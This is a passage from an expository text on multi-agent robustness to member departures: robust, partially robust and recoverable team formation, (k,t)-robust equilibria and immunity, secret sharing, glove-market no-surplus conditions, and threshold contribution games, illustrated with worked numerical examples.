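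The paper's example is a three-by-three grid of districts in an earthquake zone. A clinic costs 20 and serves its own district and those directly beside, above and below it. After a disaster, the planners can build only rescue centres, which also cost 20 but serve only their own district. Four clinics, one in the middle of each side of the grid, serve every district for 80. If one collapses, only its own district loses service, and building a rescue centre there restores it, bringing the total cost to 100.

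Adding a fifth clinic in the central square makes this plan 1-robust by the k + 1 rule, because every square is then within reach of two clinics. The five clinics cost 100, less than the large hospital and three clinics that Demirović and colleagues use for comparison, which cost 140 and which they call the cheapest 1-robust plan. Another plan puts three clinics in a row through the middle of the grid. It costs 60 and needs a repair costing 40 after any single loss. The three-, four- and five-clinic plans all cost 100 in the worst case, but they differ in how much the planners pay in advance and in whether two, one or zero squares go without care until the repair.

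The paper's experiments are better evidence that recovery saves money. On ten random problems with 150 agents and 30 skills, recoverable teams cost much less than robust ones, even including the cost of repair, and the gap grew with k. But emergency hires cost the same as ordinary ones in these experiments, which favours recovery.

### Accepting some loss

A partially robust team, like a robust one, is chosen before any members leave, but it may then lose some skills. *Algorithms for partially robust team formation* (Schwind, Demirović and colleagues, 2023) gives each skill a weight, and the weights usually add up to 1. A team is partially robust for k and t if it starts with every skill and, after any k members leave, still has skills with a total weight of at least t. With equal weights, a and b alone meet this standard for k = 1 and t = 2/3, because whichever stays has two of the three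 skills.

The main example is an exhibition at which half the visitors speak Chinese, 40 per cent Japanese and 10 per cent French. A guide who speaks one language costs 100, or 150 if it is French. A guide who speaks two costs 180, or 230 if one is French. The organisers have a budget of 900 and worry that two guides may fall ill. Replacements charge the full price but can come only for the afternoon.

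| Guides hired | Cost | Visitors still served after the worst two absences | Highest repair cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese; French–Japanese (cheapest) | 330 | 0% | 330 | 660 |
| Chinese; French; Japanese (recoverable) | 350 | 10% | 230 | 580 |
| Three Chinese–Japanese; French (partially robust) | 690 | 90% | 150 | 840 |
| Chinese; Chinese–Japanese; Chinese–French; two French–Japanese (robust) | 970 | 100% | 0 | 970 |

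The recoverable team has the lowest total, but it could leave nine visitors in ten without a guide all morning. The partially robust team avoids this and fits the budget. But its 90 per cent is an average, and if the French-speaking guide falls ill, the French visitors would have no guide.

Partial robustness saves the most when some skills are expensive but have little weight, like French here. Schwind and colleagues found large savings on artificial maps where the agents are service sites and the skills are inhabited squares weighted by population. On one map, full protection against the loss of any one site cost 41. Letting up to 1 per cent of the population lose service reduced the cost to 30, plus at most 4 for repairs. The cheapest ordinary plan there could lose 80 per cent of its coverage if one site failed.

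The order of events also affects how hard these teams are to find. For a robust team, the k + 1 rule removes the need to search through possible losses. Partial robustness has no such shortcut, because the designer must work out which k departures would do the most damage. This problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, like the search for rules in the previous section. Recoverability adds a search for replacements after each possible loss and is Σ₃ᵖ-complete, one level higher. If k is a fixed constant, recoverability is only NP-complete, since the number of possible losses then grows only polynomially. On maps with about 540 possible sites, Schwind and colleagues found the best partially robust team within an hour in most cases, while the existing method for recoverable teams solved none.

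### Groups that someone else will pair up

A group can also be robust to a bad pairing of its members, which differs from robustness to removal because nobody leaves. *Robust Multiagent Collaboration Through Weighted Max-Min T-Joins* (Alipour, 2026) studies how to choose an even number of agents who may then be paired in the least favourable way. Each possible pair has a score, such as how different two reviewers of a paper are. A group's value is the total score of its worst pairing, and the goal is to choose the group with the highest value.

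If a group is scored by how far apart its members' opinions are, losing members can raise its score, whereas in the skills model an extra member never reduces what the team can do. Suppose four reviewers stand at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a scale of opinion, and the group's score is the lowest total distance that can result from dividing it into pairs. Pairing neighbours gives the lowest total, 1 + 1 = 2. If the reviewers at 1 and 10 drop out, the score rises to 11. Alipour saw a small effect of this kind in data on scientists' joint publications, where a group of 60 scored 7.95 and the same group with six more members scored 7.86.

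The paper's algorithm finds a group whose score is within a factor of roughly 2 ln n of the best possible, where n is the number of candidates. In tests that chose reviewers from 30 to 70 candidates, the best possible score was at most 1.19 times the score the algorithm found. The method does not cover a single departure, which would leave an odd number of agents, one of them without a partner.

### What the skills model leaves out

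The k + 1 rule is only as reliable as the list of skills it uses. Andrejczuk, Berger and colleagues (2016), in *The Composition and Formation of Effective Teams*, point out that most such models assume that skills never change and treat a skill as something an agent either has or lacks, so a barely competent backup counts as much as an expert.

Some of the knowledge a team needs also arises only after the designer has chosen the members. Agents a and c may both be able to repair a pump, but if a did the first half of the repair, perhaps only a knows which valve is shut. Adding this knowledge to the model as a fourth skill would make the team fail the test for 1-robustness. The designer could not have listed it when hiring, so the members have to share such knowledge as they work.

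Okimoto and colleagues' model also leaves out workload. It does not assign members to particular tasks, so one agent can count as the last holder of two skills. If each of the three skills is a full-time job, the team of three is not robust, because a and b can't do all three jobs after c leaves. Adding a second agent with the same skills as a would solve this, because any three of the four could then take one job each. Overlapping skills would still require fewer agents than copying, which would take six.

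Larger teams need more coordination, but the sum of the members' prices doesn't include it. *A QUBO Framework for Team Formation* (2025) lists coordination as a separate cost that depends on which experts work together. If every pair in the example costs 1 to coordinate, the two-agent team costs 3 in total and the three-agent team costs 6. Robustness then doubles the total cost, whereas it added only half when coordination was free.

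Finally, real agents have goals of their own. A spare member may do little work if the others can manage without it, and an agent may ask for more than its listed price. In the six-agent example, every 1-robust team must include the agent priced at 9, so the designer of such a team must pay whatever that agent demands, even though the team would still have every skill if that agent later left.

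## A bargaining table that one party leaves

Agents with their own goals may leave because they benefit from leaving, not just because they break down. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gives an example in which no agent benefits from leaving, but a single departure reduces everyone else's payoff to zero. A group of n agents sits at a bargaining table. If they all stay, each gets 2. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0.

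Everyone staying is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. If an agent leaves alone, its payoff drops from 2 to 1. Agents that leave together also get 1 each, so no coalition gains by leaving. But if one agent leaves anyway, perhaps because its software crashes, the other n − 1 agents get nothing.

This becomes more likely as the group grows. Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance of dropping out by accident. In a group of 10, if one agent stays, the other nine will all remain about 91 per cent of the time, so staying is worth about 1.83 on average. In a group of 70, the chance that all the others remain is just under half, so staying is worth slightly less than the 1 that an agent can get by leaving at once.

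Everyone leaving is also a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that stays behind gets 0 instead of 1. In this equilibrium no agent can hurt the others, who get 1 whether it stays or leaves. The agents can therefore become independent of each other, but only by giving up half of what they could earn together.

Halpern's payoffs cover the case where an agent leaves during the bargaining. If that agent had never been invited, the others could presumably have bargained without it and received 2 each. So here too, an agent's absence from the start can be harmless even though its departure midway is harmful.

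### Resilience, immunity and robust equilibrium

In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006), Abraham, Dolev and colleagues define one property for what deviating agents gain and another for how they affect the other agents. Let σ be a joint strategy, which assigns a strategy to every agent in N, and let uᵢ(σ) be agent i's expected payoff when everyone follows σ. Let (τ_C, σ_−C) denote the case in which the agents in a set C switch to τ while everyone else follows σ.

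The joint strategy σ is k-resilient if, for every coalition C of at most k agents, every alternative τ_C and every i in C,

uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(τ_C, σ_−C).

It is t-immune if, for every set T of at most t agents, every alternative τ_T and every i outside T,

uᵢ(τ_T, σ_−T) ≥ uᵢ(σ).

So deviating agents gain nothing under k-resilience, and the other agents lose nothing under t-immunity. Staying at the table is k-resilient for every k, but it is not even 1-immune. (The resilience of the computer room's rules, by contrast, was the number of agents that could break them without defeating the objective, which is closer to t.)

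A Nash equilibrium need not be 2-resilient. In another of Halpern's examples, each agent chooses 0 or 1, and everyone gets 1 if all choose 0. If exactly two agents choose 1, those two get 2 and the rest get 0. Otherwise, everyone gets 0. When all choose 0, no agent gains by switching alone, but any pair gains by switching together.

A (k,t)-robust equilibrium is t-immune and meets a further condition. For all sets C and T with no member in common, of at most k and t agents, all strategies φ_C and τ_T, and every i in C,

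uᵢ(τ_T, σ_−T) ≥ uᵢ(φ_C, τ_T, σ_−(C∪T)).

In words, no coalition of up to k agents can gain by abandoning σ, whatever up to t other agents do. The 2006 definition consists of this inequality alone. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) add an explicit immunity requirement in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*. A Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1, t = 0. At the bargaining table, the strategy in which everyone leaves is (k,t)-robust whenever k + t is less than n, because at least one agent outside both groups still leaves.

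The t agents may be malicious, but they may also have faulty computers or goals that the designer did not foresee. Halpern's example is the file-sharing network Gnutella, where almost 70 per cent of users shared no files and the top 1 per cent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. Sharing seemed to burden those hosts without benefiting them, so a designer who assumed ordinary self-interest would not have predicted that they would share.

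### How immunity differs from surviving a removal

If a strategy σ is 1-immune, the other agents lose nothing whatever one agent does. That agent might follow σ for a while and then fall silent, so 1-immunity covers an agent falling silent at any moment. The others keep following σ, so they need no new plan. If silence has the same effect as absence, 1-immunity therefore implies the no-loss version of robustness to removal.

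Surviving the removal of any one agent does not guarantee 1-immunity, which also covers lies, sabotage and hoarding. For example, the computer room survives the removal of any user, but following its rule is not 1-immune, because agent a can keep the printer.

Two variants are less strict. In *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults*, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2021) define t-crash-immunity, under which a faulty agent follows the protocol until it stops, though its last message may reach only some of the others. This variant is the closest to removing an agent midway. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) still allows faulty agents to deviate arbitrarily, but lets each of the other agents lose up to some amount r. In the bargaining example, r would have to be 2, the whole payoff.

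Tolerating absent agents can also make it easier for a remaining agent to cheat. Suppose five agents must agree on a value over a network that can delay messages for an unknown time. If they must be able to decide even after any two crash, any three must be enough for a decision. A cheater can then support one value with two of the others and a different value with the remaining two. Each group of three reaches a decision before it hears from the other. On a blockchain, the cheater might use the disagreement to spend the same money twice.

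Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove that this problem arises whenever k + 2t ≥ n, unless the protocol rewards coalition members for betraying their coalition. Here n is the number of agents, t is the number of crashes the protocol must survive, and k is the number of agents that would profit from a disagreement. Without such a reward, protocols that survive the largest possible number of crashes, just under half the group, cannot tolerate even one agent that would profit from a disagreement.

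### Splitting a secret among several holders

Secret sharing lets a group recover a secret even if some of its members vanish. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) describes Shamir's scheme, in which any m of n holders can recover the secret, while fewer than m learn nothing about it. The issuer picks a random polynomial f of degree m − 1 whose value at zero is the secret, and gives holder i the share f(i). Any m shares determine the polynomial, so the secret can still be recovered after up to n − m holders vanish.

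With three holders and m = 2, the polynomial is a straight line. If the secret is 5 and the random slope is 3, the shares modulo 17 are 8, 11 and 14. Any two shares determine the line, and its value at zero is the secret. A single share is consistent with every possible secret, because some line connects it to each one.

False shares are harder to tolerate than missing ones. If the second holder reports 12 instead of 11, the three points no longer lie on a line, but nobody can tell which of them is wrong. A fourth holder's share would identify the false one, since the other three points would still lie on a line. In general, m + t shares are enough to tolerate t missing ones, and m + 2t are enough to correct t false ones. When m = 1, each holder can produce the secret alone, and these numbers become the t + 1 and 2t + 1 copies in Schneider's analysis of fault tolerance.

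When any m of a key's n parts are enough to decrypt, a larger m protects better against collusion but tolerates fewer losses. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* describes a 2025 election at the International Association for Cryptologic Research. Three trustees each held part of the key, and the system needed all three parts to decrypt the result, so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost his part, and the association had to annul the election. For the rerun it adopted a scheme in which any two of the three parts are enough, as the journalist Turner reported. In general, an m-of-n scheme survives n − m losses and resists m − 1 colluders. These numbers add up to n − 1, so for a fixed n, tolerating one more loss means resisting one fewer colluder.

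### Why holders may keep their shares back

Self-interested holders may not take part even when all of them are present. Halpern and Teague assume that each holder wants most to learn the secret and, second, wants as few others as possible to learn it. All holders send their shares simultaneously, so one holder's choice cannot influence the rest. If exactly m − 1 others send their shares, a holder that withholds its own learns the secret, while those m − 1 fall one share short. In every other case, withholding does not affect whether the holder learns the secret. Withholding is therefore never worse than sending and is sometimes better.

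If the number of shares needed to recover the secret (m) is less than the total (n), everyone sending their share is still a Nash equilibrium. When all the others send theirs, they can recover the secret without the last share, so its holder has no reason either to keep it or to send it. Spare shares therefore protect the group against the loss of a share but also make each holder indifferent about contributing.

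Sending shares over several rounds does not help if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to send in that round, so nobody has a reason to send in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Halpern and Teague avoid this by making the number of rounds random.

In the version by Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, a trusted party gives the holders fresh shares in every round. The shares encode the secret with probability α and otherwise encode zero, which everyone knows is not the secret. The holders can't tell which until they have exchanged shares, and if anyone fails to send a share, they all stop for good. Suppose a holder gets 1 if everyone learns the secret, 0 if nobody does, and at most 4 if it learns the secret and some others do not. Withholding a share then yields at most 4α on average, while cooperating yields 1, so withholding is no better than cooperating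 if α is at most one quarter. With α at one quarter, the holders need four rounds on average to learn the secret.

The same idea works for two holders, which Halpern and Teague had thought impossible. *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited* (Gordon and Katz, 2006) also gives a protocol for that case.

This incentive works by making the holders need each other. When m = 2, two of three holders have enough shares to recover the secret, but if one holder's computer crashes before the secret appears, the attempt ends for all three. To tolerate t such failures, Abraham and colleagues let the holders continue as long as n − t shares arrive. Up to t holders can then stop sending shares without triggering the shutdown, so the threat of a shutdown no longer deters a single holder from withholding. A large enough group can still remove the motive to withhold, because a coalition too small to recover the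 secret alone cannot keep it to itself if the remaining holders can recover it without the coalition's shares.

### Replacing the trusted mediator

A mediator is a trusted party that collects messages from the agents and tells each one what it needs to know. It makes robust equilibria much easier to reach. For instance, if a general must tell soldiers whether to attack, and some of them may be traitors, the general can give the order to a mediator, which passes the same order to everyone. But the whole group then depends on the mediator and would stop if it were removed.

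Abraham, Dolev and Halpern worked out when agents can replace a mediator by sending messages to one another. They start from a (k,t)-robust equilibrium that exists with a mediator, and ask how large the group must be to reproduce it without one.

| Group size | What the agents need besides private messages | Result | Smallest such group for k = 1, t = 0 | Smallest such group for k = 1, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
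| n > 3k + 3t | Nothing | Exact | 4 | 7 |
| n > 2k + 3t | Known payoffs and a punishment | Exact | 3 | 6 |
| n > 2k + 2t | A broadcast channel | Approximate | 3 | 5 |
| n > k + 3t | Cryptography | Approximate | 2 | 5 |
| n > k + t | Cryptography and a trusted directory of keys | Approximate | 2 | 3 |

A punishment is a strategy that, if all but k + t agents use it, leaves every agent worse off than in the equilibrium. In the approximate results, agents may gain by deviating, but by no more than a chosen small amount. For each of the first four rows, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern also prove that in some games a smaller group with the same means cannot replace the mediator, although it can in others.

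In the second and fourth rows, tolerating one more unpredictable agent requires three more members, while tolerating one more self-interested agent requires two or one. Fear of detection or punishment can restrain an agent whose goals are known, but it may have no effect on an agent whose goals are unknown.

These results also assume that the agents act in step, so a missing message reveals a failure. Without a common clock, a crashed agent looks the same as a slow one. *Computer Science and Game Theory* (Halpern, 2008) cites the classic result that no deterministic protocol can then guarantee agreement if even one agent may crash. Randomised protocols can still reach agreement with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes.

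### Agents that settle for good enough

Whether agents stay after a shock also depends on their own choices. In *The Resilience Game*, Goodrich, Leaf and colleagues (2023) study groups whose members' goals partly conflict. An outside shock changes the payoffs, which may tempt some agents to change their behaviour and so disturb the rest. The resilience game is a collection of games, one for each possible shock. A joint plan is an equilibrium of the collection if it is an equilibrium of every game in it.

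The simulation has three sales agents, each with a home area and its own technology to promote to 80 potential adopters linked in a network. Adopters choose a technology once enough of their neighbours have done so, and an agent counts as a neighbour while it is making a sales pitch. The agents can cooperate by selling only in their own areas, team up by visiting each area together, or defect by selling to anyone. The shocks change how easily adopters are persuaded. In the normal case an adopter needs two neighbours with the technology, and in the other six cases it needs one, three, or a fixed fraction of its neighbours between 15 and 45 per cent.

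Agents that maximised their payoffs had a reason to defect from both cooperative plans in all seven cases, including the normal one. When all three defected, some adopters ended up with no technology, and the losses were especially large when adopters were hard to persuade. Agents that were content with any payoff above a set level had no reason to defect. When they teamed up, their payoffs fell after a shock but stayed above that level. When they sold separately, their payoffs fell below it in the hardest cases. They then had a reason to change their plan, but defecting would not have raised their payoffs above the level again.

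Part of this result follows from the definition, since a satisfied agent has no reason to change anything. Goodrich and colleagues also warn that the result depends on the agents not aiming too high. No sales agent disappears in the simulation, so the result is evidence about temptation after a shock, not about the loss of a partner.

An agent content with 2 would stay at the bargaining table even if someone offered it 3 to leave, while a payoff-maximising agent would leave. But if the content agent's computer crashed, the others would still get 0.

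Leaf, Adams and colleagues, in *Resilience for Goal-Based Agents*, found a similar trade-off when there is only one goal. In their case studies, the algorithms that coped best with shocks kept many routes to the goal open but often missed the best route when nothing went wrong.

### The price of demanding immunity

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but Halpern points out that a (k,t)-robust equilibrium may not exist once k exceeds 1 or t exceeds 0. *SoK* (2019), a survey of security models for cryptocurrencies, describes this kind of robustness as hard to achieve in practice.

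Wong, Levy and colleagues, in *Regret-freedom isn't free* (2011), go further and prove that no useful (k,t)-robust equilibrium exists if faults are possible and communication is necessary and costly. A (k,t)-robust strategy must be the best choice whatever the faulty agents do, including when they crash at the start. Wong and colleagues compare this to demanding that theft insurance be the best choice whether or not anyone steals the car. Some agent has to send the first message, and if the recipient has already crashed, the sender would have done better to stay silent. Silence would not have changed how the others treated the sender, because it cannot prove that it sent anything.

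The proof needs only one silent agent, but it does not rule out robustness to removal, because it shows that the sender has a regret rather than a loss. Suppose the three relay agents each send their message through both of the others, and C disappears. A's message still arrives through B, and A sends no more messages than before. A would have done slightly better by not writing to C, so the plan is not (1,1)-robust, but neither A nor B is worse off for C's absence. Immunity to arbitrary behaviour is harder to achieve here, because C could stay and flood A with messages, which would hurt A if receiving them also lowers its payoff.

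The regret in the proof is also no larger than the payoff lost by sending the wasted message. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) defines approximate versions of immunity and robustness that allow small gains and losses. If sending messages reduces payoffs only slightly compared with what is at stake, the proof no longer applies once the allowance covers that reduction.

Having many agents can also make a system more robust. *PREStO* (2019), a framework for comparing blockchain protocols, cites work showing that large anonymous games, in which it does not matter who takes which action, tolerate both irrational agents and coalitions. The bargaining table is also anonymous, but a single departure eliminates the others' payoffs, however many agents there are.

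Wong and colleagues instead propose replacing the no-regret requirement with an assumption about what agents expect. An agent might assign probabilities to the possible faults or prepare for the worst case. They show that cooperation can last under either assumption in a repeated game where an agent benefits in each round if enough others send it a message. When agents prepare for the worst case, each one messages every agent that has never ignored it, and stops sending messages altogether once more than t others have ignored it.

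Up to t agents can then disappear, and the rest still get enough messages. With five agents, t = 1, two messages needed and each round worth 90 per cent of the one before, this is an equilibrium if the benefit is at least about 9.2 times the cost of a message. An agent could usually ignore one partner without losing its own benefit. The possibility that t others are already ignoring that partner deters it, because one more agent doing so would make the partner stop and the whole exchange collapse.

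## A glove market in which the others lose nothing

In the bargaining example, the rules fixed what each agent got. In many other groups, the members earn something together and then divide it, so whether a departure hurts the others depends on how much of the total the departing agent was taking.

Cooperative game theory studies this kind of group. A cooperative game with transferable payoffs consists of a set of agents N and a function v, where v(S) is the most that a coalition S can earn on its own. "Transferable" means that the members can divide their earnings however they like. A division x gives each agent i an amount xᵢ, and the amounts add up to v(N). The function v already accounts for re-planning, because v(N − i) is the most the others can earn once i has gone.

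### What a departure costs the others

Before agent i leaves, the others have v(N) − xᵢ between them. Afterwards they have v(N − i). Their joint loss is therefore

[v(N) − xᵢ] − v(N − i) = [v(N) − v(N − i)] − xᵢ,

which is i's marginal contribution minus i's payoff. The others lose nothing if i was getting at least its marginal contribution, and they neither lose nor gain if

xᵢ = v(N) − v(N − i).

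Suppose a group earns 12 and would earn 9 without agent i. If i gets 3, the others have 9 whether it stays or leaves. If i gets only 1, the others have 11 while it stays and lose 2 when it leaves.

If the equation holds for every agent, the marginal contributions must add up to v(N). If they add up to more, at least one agent's departure must leave the others worse off. This is because the others' losses, calculated for each departure separately and then summed, equal the excess however v(N) is divided. The division affects only which departures cause those losses.

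These are the others' joint losses. If their total stays the same, each can keep what they had, but they may also bargain again and divide it differently.

Economists call the equation the no-surplus condition. *The No-Surplus Condition as a Characterization of Perfectly Competitive Equilibrium* (Ostroy, 1978) and *A characterization of perfectly competitive economies with production* (Makowski, 1980) used it to describe markets in which no agent can influence prices. *General Equilibrium and Market Socialism* (Makowski and Ostroy, 1992) explains the connection. In a perfectly competitive market, everyone who trades with an agent has a perfect substitute for it. If the agent received less than it contributed, its partners would be worse off without it, so the substitute would not be perfect.

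Even when everyone takes prices as given, the others can lose when one agent leaves. Suppose a worker produces 10 on the first day, 8 on the second and 6 on the third, and the firm pays 6 for each day, the amount produced on the last. The worker earns 18 for producing 24, so the firm loses 6 if the worker leaves. Makowski and Ostroy also mention Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera. A sole producer that charged only its costs would make no profit, but its customers could lose a great deal if it closed. For them to lose nothing, it would have to charge so much that they gained nothing by buying from it.

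### Two left gloves and one right glove

In a standard example with three agents, A and B each own a left glove and R owns a right glove. A pair sells for 1, and a single glove is worthless. An agent that leaves takes its glove with it.

Without A, the other two can still sell a pair, so A's marginal contribution is 0, and the same is true of B. Without R there is no pair, so R's contribution is 1. The three contributions add up to 1, which is v(N), and the condition holds if R takes everything.

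Competition pushes the agents towards this division. If R is about to pay A 0.1 for its glove, B can offer to accept 0.05, which leaves both R and B better off. Someone can undercut any positive price in this way. The division in which R gets 1 is in the core, the set of divisions in which no coalition receives less than it could earn on its own. Shapley and Shubik, in *The Assignment Game I*, proved that in two-sided markets where everyone buys or sells one unit, the core divisions are those produced by prices that balance supply and demand. Here, two agents want to sell left gloves at any positive price and only one wants to buy, so the balancing price is zero.

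When R leaves, the group's earnings fall from 1 to 0, but A and B lose nothing because they were already getting nothing. R is necessary for the group's success, and the group passes the no-loss test for R's departure only because R was keeping all the gains.

If A leaves, R and B can still earn 1 together, but B is now the only seller of left gloves and may demand half. R would then lose 0.5, although R and B together lose nothing. With a third left-glove owner, two would remain after any one of them departed, and they would still undercut each other. R could then keep the whole 1, so the market would meet the stricter definition from the opening section, under which no individual may lose.

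### Equal numbers of gloves

With one owner of each kind of glove, each owner's marginal contribution is 1. These contributions add up to 2, but the pair sells for 1, so at least one owner's departure must leave the other worse off. If the two split the money equally, either one loses 0.5 when the other leaves. If R takes everything, the other owner loses nothing when R leaves, but R loses 1 when the other owner leaves.

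A bigger market doesn't remove the problem. With n owners of each kind, the group earns n, and each of the 2n agents has a marginal contribution of 1. Under an equal split everyone gets 0.5, so when one agent leaves, the others lose 0.5 in total, however large n is. The average loss per remaining agent shrinks, though, from 0.5 when n is 1 to about 0.026 when n is 10 and 0.00025 when n is 1,000.

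That average can be very misleading. If the remaining agents stay with their partners, only the departed agent's partner loses anything, and it loses its whole 0.5. If they compete for new partners, far more of them may lose. Suppose one of 1,000 left-glove owners leaves. With 999 left gloves for 1,000 right ones, the right-glove owners undercut each other until they get nothing. Those 1,000 agents, about half the market, each lose their entire payoff of 0.5, while the 999 remaining left-glove owners gain 0.5 each, so the net loss is still 0.5.

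*Perfect competition in the continuous assignment model* (Gretsky, Ostroy and Zame, 1999) centers on whether the total gains from trade are differentiable with respect to the population, which roughly means that they change smoothly as people come and go. In the glove market, the total equals the number of left gloves or the number of right gloves, whichever is smaller. When the two numbers are equal, adding a left glove leaves the total unchanged, while removing one lowers it by 1. The total therefore has a kink at that point, however large the market is.

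Adding one left-glove owner restores the condition. With 1,001 left gloves and 1,000 right ones, each left-glove owner contributes 0 and each right-glove owner contributes 1, which adds up to the 1,000 that the group earns. With e spare left gloves, the others jointly lose nothing after any e departures, much as a team with e + 1 holders of every skill can lose any e members. But the spare glove lowers the competitive price of left gloves to zero, so the 1,000 agents that were getting 0.5 for theirs now get nothing.

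### Veto players

R is a veto player, meaning no coalition can earn anything without it. The connection with robustness is clearest in games where a coalition earns either 1 or 0, the whole group earns 1, and extra members do no harm. In these games, a veto player's marginal contribution is 1 and everyone else's is 0.

| Number of veto players | Does the group still earn 1 after any one departure? | Can every departure leave the others with no joint loss? | Divisions in the core |
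|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes, however they divide the 1 | None |
| One | No | Yes, if the veto player takes everything | The veto player takes everything |
| Two or more | No | No | The veto players share the 1 in any way |

The first row has an empty core, though it may look ideal. In the core, agent i can't get more than its marginal contribution, since otherwise the others would do better without it. For i's departure not to hurt the others, i must get at least that much. Both conditions hold for every agent only if each gets exactly its marginal contribution, which in the first row would mean paying out nothing.

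Suppose any two of three agents can do a job worth 1. If all three split the payment equally, two of them can drop the third and take half each. The third can then offer one of them 0.6 to switch sides, and so on without end. No division of the payment is stable, because the group can do without any one of its members.

Agents can find it easier to agree on how to divide what they earn when they are unreliable. *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* (Bachrach, Meir and colleagues, 2012) studies games in which each agent survives only with some probability, and a coalition's value is the chance that its survivors can win. It shows that the risk of failure can turn an empty core into a non-empty one. In the three-agent job, if each agent survives with probability 0.9, a pair succeeds with probability 0.81 and all three together with probability 0.972. An equal split of 0.972 gives a pair 0.648,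 so the pair does better by itself. If each agent survives with probability 0.7, a pair is worth 0.49 and all three are worth 0.784. A pair's share of that is about 0.523, so it does better to keep the third agent as a backup.

For the same reason, the third agent's departure now leaves the other two about 0.033 worse off. An equal split makes departures harmless but is unstable when the survival probability is above 0.75. Below 0.75, the split is stable but departures hurt the remaining agents.

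### How students divided the money

People do not usually let the veto player take everything. In *Effects of Group Size and Communication Availability On Coalition Bargaining*, Murnighan and Roth (1980) ran a version of the glove market with shoes. In groups of three to seven, one student owned a right shoe, each of the others owned a left shoe, and a pair was worth 100 points. Each group reached at least ten agreements, and half the groups could also exchange written messages.

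In the core, the owner of the right shoe gets all 100 points. In groups of three, that student got 62.8 on average, and the other two shared the remaining 37.2, which they would have lost without the right shoe. In groups of seven, the owner averaged 87.1, so the others would have lost only 12.9. These results were closer to the Shapley value, which is an agent's marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the agents could join. With three students, the owner of the right shoe completes a pair in four of the six orders, so the owner's Shapley value is 66.7 points. With seven students, it is 85.7.

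Messages helped the weaker side. In groups of three, the owner of the right shoe earned 67.8 points without messages and 57.7 with them. Students who could exchange messages also included all three in the deal more often, in 11 of 50 agreements compared with 3 of 50. An earlier three-person experiment, *The Effects of Communication and Information Availability in an Experimental Study*, also found that messages tended to reduce the monopolist's payoff. In the largest groups without messages, the right-shoe owner's average rose from 73 points in the first round to over 99 by the fifth, close to the core. The students were bargaining over points for course credit, so the exact figures may not carry over to other bargainers. But the results show that how much the others stand to lose can depend on whether they can talk to each other.

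### Whether a designer should want this

The best argument for the no-surplus condition is that if an agent always receives what it adds, the choice that is best for the agent is also best for the group. Suppose a fourth agent, D, joins A, B and R, and can bring either a left glove for free or a right glove at a cost of 0.6. A second right glove makes a second pair possible, so it adds 0.4 after costs. If D receives its marginal contribution, it earns 0.4 by bringing the right glove and nothing by bringing the left one. If all four agents share the sales equally, D loses 0.1 with the right glove and gains 0.25 with the left, so it brings the left one, which adds nothing for the group.

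Makowski and Ostroy (1995), in *Appropriation and Efficiency*, treat this alignment of private rewards with social contributions as one of two conditions for an efficient market. The other is an assumption that rules out coordination failures over which goods to produce. *Competitive pricing and the core* connects perfect substitutes with being unable to gain by misrepresenting one's preferences.

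Once D has brought a right glove, there are two gloves of each kind. Paying all four agents their marginal contributions would then take 4, but the sales bring in only 2. Vickrey, Clarke and Groves devised schemes that pay agents their marginal contributions, plus or minus a lump sum. Makowski and Ostroy point out that these schemes typically need money from outside. A designer who supplied the missing 2 would give every agent the right incentive, but the agents would still depend on each other. If R left, the marginal contributions of A and B, and therefore their payments, would drop from 1 to 0.

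Where the condition holds without a subsidy, as in the original market, the agents that get nothing have no reason to take part. If bringing a glove costs A and B even 0.05 each, both will stay away, and R will have nobody to trade with. They also have no selfish reason to keep R running. If R crashes and only A or B can restart it, at a cost of 0.1, neither will, although a restart would let the group earn 1. If R had been giving each of them 0.2, either would have had a reason to restart it. But they would also have lost 0.4 between them if it stayed down, because the others lose exactly what R shares with them when it leaves.

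So a designer who wants AI agents to help one another should not aim for this condition alone. It does not measure whether the work still gets done, and unlike t-immunity, it does not cover the harm an agent can do by staying. If one company runs all the agents, it chooses their payoffs, perhaps as a training signal based on marginal contributions, and its customers care only about the number of pairs. The company should then check v(N − i) directly, which would immediately show that every pair depends on R.

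The obvious remedy is to add a second right glove. If the customer wants only one pair, any one of the four agents can then leave without preventing the sale. But with no veto player, the core is empty, so agents with separate owners could keep abandoning one deal for another. A company that owns all four can avoid this by deciding how to divide the proceeds.

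## A shared task with more contributors than it needs

The glove owners had a payment to divide, so each could hold out for a share. Often, though, every member of a group benefits, even those that didn't help, as when any one of several programs on a network can raise an alarm for all. In such cases, each agent only decides whether to do some of the work.

Suppose n agents face a task that succeeds if at least k of them contribute. An agent that contributes loses c, and if the task succeeds, every agent gains b, including those that did nothing. We assume b is larger than c. The agents choose once, simultaneously.

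Let m be the number of contributors. The task survives the removal of any one of them if m − 1 ≥ k. No contributor is then pivotal, because the others finish the task with or without it. Each contributor gets b − c, but would get b if it stopped, so each gains c by stopping. This means that the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium. If every agent makes a definite choice rather than a random one, no equilibrium includes a spare contributor. (Whether an agent is responsible for a result that it could not have changed alone is a separate question.)

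Take five agents with k = 3, b = 4 and c = 1. If four contribute, each gets 3 and would get 4 by stopping. If exactly three contribute, each would drop from 3 to 0 by stopping, and an idle agent would lose 1 by joining. This is an equilibrium, but if any of the three disappears, the task fails and the other two each lose 1. The only other pure equilibrium is the one in which nobody contributes, since a lone contributor can't reach the threshold.

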